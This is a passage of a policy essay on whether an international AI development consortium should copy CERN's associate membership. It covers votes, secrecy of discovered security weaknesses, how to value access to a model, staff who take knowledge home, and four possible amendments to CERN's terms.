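Several authors have made parts of the case for a cheaper class of membership. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Many states want a part in developing advanced AI.
2. Few of them can pay a full share.
3. A cheaper class of membership would bring the project money, talent and legitimacy.
4. If the cheaper class has no vote, the main funders keep control and have less reason to refuse newcomers.

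A consortium should therefore offer something like CERN's associate status.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory tests of frontier AI models before release. They also wanted the United Nations to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. Many governments evidently want influence over advanced AI, but these governments asked for oversight of the developers, and associate membership of CERN gives a state very little oversight.

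The second premise is safer. The Centre for Future Generations' estimate of €30–35 billion over three years comes to about €11 billion a year, so a state with a 4% share would owe more than €400 million annually. Costs at the frontier may rise much further. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

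Money is the weakest part of the third premise, since CERN's associates pay only about 3.5% of the combined contributions from members and associates. Talent is a better reason, because Forethought suggests that foreign researchers may grow reluctant to help build AGI if the United States alone would control it. Forethought also lists greater legitimacy as an advantage of an international project, but a government that can only observe probably adds less of it than one that has agreed to the project's decisions.

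Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, offers support for the fourth premise. They expect a small group to negotiate faster and run a project more easily. One of their suggestions is to start with a few founders who have full access to the technology and later admit a larger group with limited access. But they do not propose denying the larger group a vote, and Intelsat gave even its smallest investors a vote.

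Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of the research network CAIRNE, make the broadest case for copying CERN. They attribute its success to six features:

- a treaty between governments
- independence from industry and from any single government, with only public funding
- one scientific and one political delegate from each member
- stable, long-term money
- a central site
- scientists who later take their knowledge home

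Associate status is not on the list, so a government could accept everything Hoos and Irgens say about CERN and still reject CERN's terms for associates.

### When the results are secret

CERN can offer its associates little because its main product is public. An AI consortium's main product would be its models, and it could have good reasons to keep some of them, or discoveries made with them, private.

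A recent case shows what can be at stake, though it involves two companies rather than a consortium. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

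Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the findings had prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency three days earlier. The agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

The secrecy seems justified, because the methods could help attackers. But it left governments in unequal positions. The US government knew about the weaknesses before the public did and had a say in the timing of the announcement. The companies' statement mentions no other government. Everyone can now act on the warning, but a government that heard earlier had more time to protect its systems.

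If a consortium made a discovery like this, its full members would presumably hear first. An associate on CERN's terms would have no right to early notice, and Petropoulos and colleagues would keep partial members out of the more secure programmes. A country that misses out at CERN loses some posts and orders, but in an AI consortium it could lose months in which to protect its banks and ministries.

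A consortium could promise to warn its associates about weaknesses as early as it warns its members, without publishing everything it knows. Anthropic and OpenAI gave this kind of warning when they disclosed that the weaknesses exist and that the new post-quantum standards are unaffected, without explaining how to exploit the old standards.

Associates would also need some assurance that the secrecy was necessary. Petropoulos and colleagues want secrecy to be an exception and would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme. An associate could not judge the reasons for itself, but under their plan a board of independent experts would audit the laboratory and publish part of its findings. Associates could reasonably ask to help choose those experts.

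### What is access to a model worth?

CERN can cap what associate members get back because everything it counts has a monetary value recorded on an invoice or a payslip, but access to an AI model has no such obvious value.

Suppose an AI consortium has a budget of €10 billion a year and copies CERN's terms. A state with a 4% share would pay €400 million as a full member. As an associate paying 10% of that, it would owe €40 million, and what it got back should not exceed that amount. The table gives two ways to value each benefit. All the figures are invented.

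| What the associate gets in a year | Lower valuation | Higher valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 jobs | €18 million in pay | €18 million in pay |
| Contracts for its firms | €8 million in invoices | €8 million in invoices |
| Use of the best model | €5 million, the cost of running it | €60 million, the price to a commercial customer |
| A share of €2 billion in profits | €8 million, in proportion to what it paid | €80 million, in proportion to its 4% full share |
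| Total | €39 million | €166 million |

The associate is just within its ceiling on the lower valuation, but on the higher one it has received more than four times that limit. Both methods are defensible, so whoever chose between them would in effect decide how much the associate could have, and under CERN's terms the full members would make that choice.

A copy of the model's weights would be even harder to value, because copying the file costs almost nothing but training a replacement might cost €4 billion. If valued at €4 billion, a single copy would use up the associate's ceiling for a century.

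There is also less reason to limit access to a model than to limit contracts. If an Indian firm wins a CERN order, a firm in a country that pays the full rate loses it. A ministry in an associate country can use an AI model without depriving others of anything except computing time. Full members might still want to reserve the model to give their own firms an advantage, but that is a different aim from sharing a fixed amount of work fairly.

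A ceiling on profits would be worse, because the associate would lose its €40 million if the project failed and could at best get it back however much the project made. Countries accept a similar ceiling at CERN because CERN has no profits to distribute.

An AI consortium could apply CERN's ceiling to jobs, contracts and computing time, with computing time valued at a fixed price per processor hour. Access to models and any share of the profits would need separate rules.

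Even the limit on contracts would work differently. Data centres would take roughly €7–8 billion of the consortium's €10 billion if it spent the same proportion on them as the Centre's laboratory. Much of that would go on advanced chips, which few countries can supply. Firms in other countries would compete mostly for buildings, power and cooling, where one large order could easily exceed €40 million. The associate's firms, like those of CERN's smaller associates, could not realistically win the biggest contracts.

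### Staff who take their knowledge home

Most people from associate countries who work at CERN eventually leave, and CERN's supporters see that as a benefit. Hoos and Irgens consider it a very effective way to transfer knowledge. In a 2025 survey of former CERN staff and users, 95% of the 982 respondents thought their experience had helped their careers, according to AlphaGalileo. People with good memories of CERN were probably more likely to reply, but the result fits what small associates such as Latvia have gained from associate membership.

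The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers the same movement of people a serious risk. He doubts that a "CERN for AGI" with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could stop them from stealing ideas, code or models before these were safe to release. He notes that physicists at CERN do not have this problem, and thinks that preventing such theft might be daunting even for a group limited to allied countries.

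Legal protection for staff would need particular care. Cyprus's 2025 agreement requires it to join CERN's protocol on privileges and immunities, partly to keep staff independent of governments. A consortium with valuable secrets would have to agree in advance when it would lift a suspect's immunity and which country would investigate.

CERN's practice of giving associates' nationals only fixed-term posts could also make leaks more likely, although Bostrom does not discuss this. If an AI consortium did the same and let these staff do secret work, they would leave at the end of their contracts knowing how to train its models, even if it had stopped them from copying files.

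The simplest precaution is to give these staff only the less sensitive work, as the Centre's plan would. But then they would take home mostly what the laboratory was going to publish anyway. Alternatively, the consortium could vet each applicant and offer longer posts to those who passed, with a waiting period before they could join a competitor. This would give the associate's scientists more valuable experience, but fewer of them would bring it home soon.

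The extra risk from admitting associates' nationals may be smaller than it looks, because AI companies already employ people from many countries and researchers often change employers. Keeping countries out also carries risks. Forethought's 2026 proposal would give non-members benefits partly so that they have less reason to steal a model or race to build their own. A participant in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argued similarly that members would have less incentive to develop frontier AI themselves.

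Forethought also proposes encrypting the weights and distributing the pieces among the founding members, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. That might protect the model, but not the ideas behind it.

CERN's practice seems right for an open laboratory, and a steady flow of people returning home would be one of the best things such a laboratory could offer. A closed project would do better to judge people individually than to rely on nationality and short contracts.

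### Decisions that affect countries without a vote

The CERN Council mostly decides matters that affect the people who pay for the laboratory or use it. In June 2026, for example, it approved the draft budget for 2027 and each country's share of the contributions, according to CERN. An associate that disagrees may have to help pay for a machine it did not want, but the decision is unlikely to hurt anyone in its own country.

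An AI consortium's council might have to decide whether to release a model, how strict its safety limits should be or whether to stop development. If it released a model that helped criminals attack hospitals, countries without a vote could suffer as much as those with one. CERN withholds the vote from associates because they pay only a small part of the cost, and that reason seems inadequate for decisions like these.

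But if a country deserves a vote because a decision affects it, countries that pay nothing have as good a claim as associates, and the whole world would get a vote on every important release. The better argument for associates is that they helped pay for the system. Their ministers would have to defend it at home if it did harm, so they should have some chance to prevent the harm.

Countries outside the consortium could have a say through the body that the 21 governments suggested, which could convene states whenever AI capabilities crossed an agreed threshold. If it could also stop a release, votes inside the consortium would matter less. But Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement, so associates cannot count on having such a body soon.

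Some published proposals would let only a few states make decisions, even about a halt. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would at first be the only members of the agreement's governing council. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI might join later. The reasons given are that these two countries' participation matters most and that a small council can respond faster.

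Forethought's 2026 plan for an AGI project has more voters but would still let the United States win most votes alone. Shares of the votes would follow equity:

- The United States would have 52%.
- The other founders would have 15% between them.
- Non-members that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10% of the equity.
- Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

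Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing the basic goals that developers train it to follow would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the founders would have 67% of the votes, just above the threshold, so a single dissenting founder could force the others to seek support from smaller investors. This would happen less often because any equity that companies bought would carry no vote, which would give the founders a larger share of the votes.

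Speed is a good reason for letting only a few countries vote on a halt, since a dangerous system might not leave time for 40 governments to confer. It is a weaker reason for limiting the vote on a release, because waiting a few weeks seldom does much harm beyond the lost revenue. A consortium could therefore let a small group stop development quickly but include more countries, associates among them, in decisions about major releases and restarts, where delay does the least harm.

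### What could an associate do with its money instead?

A physicist who wants to study collisions at the LHC's energies has to go to CERN, but an AI consortium would have far richer competitors. CERN's members and associates owe about 1.28 billion francs for 2026, according to CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues noted that in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said the company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. This is roughly 50 times CERN's income from its members and associates.

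The consortium in the example would spend €10 billion a year, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone planned to spend in 2025. Bostrom doubts that any currently feasible "CERN for AGI" would be big enough to gain a commanding lead or could keep up with companies. If he is right, an associate would pay for limited access to models that might not be the best available.

The associate would have several other uses for €40 million a year:

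- **Buy access or computing time.** At an assumed price of €2 an hour, €40 million would pay for 20 million processor hours. That would keep about 2,300 GPUs running all year for the country's own researchers, with no ceiling on what they gained.
- **Invest in AI companies.** Bostrom proposes opening the companies that develop AGI to investors from around the world. They could issue several classes of share with the same right to profits but different numbers of votes, for example one, ten or a thousand per share. Even the lowest class would give a country a small vote and an unlimited return, while CERN's terms offer neither. The risk is that the company's home government might seize its assets or restrict foreign owners, and Bostrom devotes much of his paper to making that harder.
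- **Regulate.** Under the definition in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a "middle power" has no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy their models through its market, regional influence or regulation. This works less well for small markets. A company can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because running two standards is cheap once it has built the model.
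- **Join a different organisation.** China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a strategy of building the widest possible coalition around access and development, without requiring members to share many values. A government that wants access more than it wants a say in safety rules might prefer this.

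A country may be able to get a better deal from an AI project than CERN associates get, without paying for associate status. In Forethought's 2026 plan, non-members that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models and could trade in AI products. The project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also receive equity without investing, whereas CERN associates pay every year and own no share of CERN. The plan would reserve 10% of the project for these non-members, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would get only about 0.08% of the project.

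Countries with real bargaining power would probably refuse associate status. Forethought would make the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founders because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. It suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States if it tried to build AGI alone. The associates would then mostly be the countries with the least leverage, so the terms would need to protect them.

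Leaving could also be harder than at CERN, where an associate's obligations end with the financial year after it gives notice. A country might rely on the consortium's models to run its tax office or hospitals, and would need continued access until it could replace them, whether it chose to leave or the members expelled it. Russian institutes had more than two years' warning before they lost their place at CERN, and a public service might need as long.

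### Four possible amendments

CERN's terms could be adapted in at least four ways. The table shows where each idea comes from and what the main funders would give up by adopting it. Applying these ideas to associates of an AI consortium is an inference from the precedents, not a published proposal.

| Amendment | Where the idea comes from | Main cost to the full members |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on chosen matters | Canada's votes at ESA, and special majorities in Forethought's 2026 plan | Slower releases, and less control over them |
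| Guaranteed access to outputs | ITER's licences, and access for non-members in Forethought's 2026 plan | Lost sales, and some security risk |
| Recorded opinions | CERN's Finance Committee | Staff time, and the need to share some sensitive information |
| A dated path to full membership | Intelsat's temporary agreement of 1964 | Less control later |

**Votes on chosen matters.** Associates could vote on major releases, on restarting after a halt and on the terms of their own status, while the full members kept control of the budget. If votes were proportional to contributions, the state in the example would gain almost no power and the main funders would lose almost none, because the state supplies only 0.4% of the money.

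A right to delay might be a better compromise. If half the associates objected to a release, for example, it would have to wait a month while the members reconsidered. At profits of €2 billion a year, holding up all of the consortium's income for a month would cost it about €170 million, more than four times one associate's fee. Delaying a single new model should cost much less. Even so, the full members would be right to insist that no country could cause a delay alone.

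Bostrom describes a stronger device, meant to protect foreign investors from the US government. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. A consortium could give some keys to its associates, but it would have to set the threshold carefully, because otherwise a group of small contributors could shut down a project that others had paid for.

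**Guaranteed access to outputs** would do most to make up for the loss of CERN's open results, but it could be expensive for the consortium. In the example, the associate's use of the best model costs €5 million to provide but would sell for €60 million. If the associate would otherwise have paid the full price, the consortium gives up €60 million in sales for a €40 million fee.

The members could reduce that cost by promising associates access at the same time and price as their own public bodies and firms, instead of free access. They would still need an exception for dangerous models, and they might be tempted to overuse it. To discourage that, the consortium might refund half of an associate's fee if it withheld its best model from the associate for a year. In the example, the refund is €20 million, or 0.2% of the budget. The associate should get security warnings even when a model is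 withheld.

An AI consortium could record associates' opinions before major releases, as CERN's Finance Committee does when it formally votes on a recommendation. It could also require members to reply in writing, and publish the opinions and replies once they were no longer sensitive.

Members would give up the least under this amendment, but it is also the weakest of the four, since they could ignore every opinion. Still, a government that had dismissed a clear warning would find that awkward to explain if the harm then occurred. The associates would need to know something about the model to give a useful opinion, so even this amendment carries a small security risk.

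**A dated path to full membership.** MacAskill and Hadshar explain that the United States got favourable temporary terms for Intelsat quickly because it promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The United States expected its influence to fall and cared most about the early decisions. Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project would similarly set a deadline for permanent arrangements, either five years after AGI's arrival or 2045, whichever came first.

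An associate could move up in steps, paying 10% of a full contribution at first, then 25%, 50% and finally 100%. The state in the example would pay €40 million, €100 million, €200 million and €400 million a year, and its votes could grow in proportion. CERN already raises the payments of countries preparing for membership, but it does not give them a partial vote before they become members.

The country would also need to know the entrance fee. At the rate that CERN (2026) reports for Slovenia, 1.25 times the full annual contribution, the state in the example would owe €500 million. A fee that large would be hard to justify if much of it was for chips that were nearly obsolete, so a consortium should charge only for the current value of its equipment and models.

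The agreement would have to set a date and also specify what happens if the members miss it. Of CERN's five applicants in 2010, only Israel became a member on schedule. The associate might get its vote automatically, for instance, or be free to leave at once with part of its money back.

AI could also develop too fast for the vote to be much use. For example, an associate promised a vote in 2036 would have no vote on the consortium's most important releases if they came in 2030. The main funders may like this amendment for that reason, since they would give up no control in the years they care about most. An associate should therefore ask for a right to delay major releases as well as a fixed date for its vote.

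### Open laboratory or closed project?

An open research consortium could adopt CERN's terms with few changes. Every country would get the results, and associates would pay in return for jobs, contracts and computing time, all of which the consortium could count. Fixed-term staff could take home what they had learned without endangering anyone. Having a vote would also matter less, because the council would mainly choose research programmes.

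An open consortium would have difficulty persuading countries to pay, because a government that can download every model for free may do only that. CERN attracts associates partly because nobody else can offer its accelerators, and an AI laboratory would need something comparable. Computing time is the obvious candidate, so the consortium should probably guarantee it to associates in proportion to their fees, not just cap it.

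In a closed frontier project, CERN's terms would leave an associate country with some jobs and contracts but no right to the main product and no vote on its use. At a minimum, the country should ask for access on the same terms as members, early security warnings and a right to delay major releases. The main funders might refuse all three, with some good reasons, especially if they feared leaks. If they did refuse, the country would probably do better to spend its money elsewhere.

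A closed project that is willing to give small contributors votes may not need associate members. It could instead sell those contributors small shares that carry votes and a right to profits, as Intelsat did. The need for secrecy could still justify limiting what some shareholders see, but it would not justify capping what they earn.

A consortium may also start open and become closed, as the Centre's laboratory might. A country that had joined on CERN's terms while the models were public would then pay the same fee and get much less for it.

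Petropoulos and colleagues propose planning in advance how the laboratory's governance should change as its models become more capable. They have additional safeguards and tighter security in mind, but the plan could also cover associates' rights. For example, the first time the laboratory withheld a model from the public, associates could automatically gain either access to it or the right to leave immediately with a refund.
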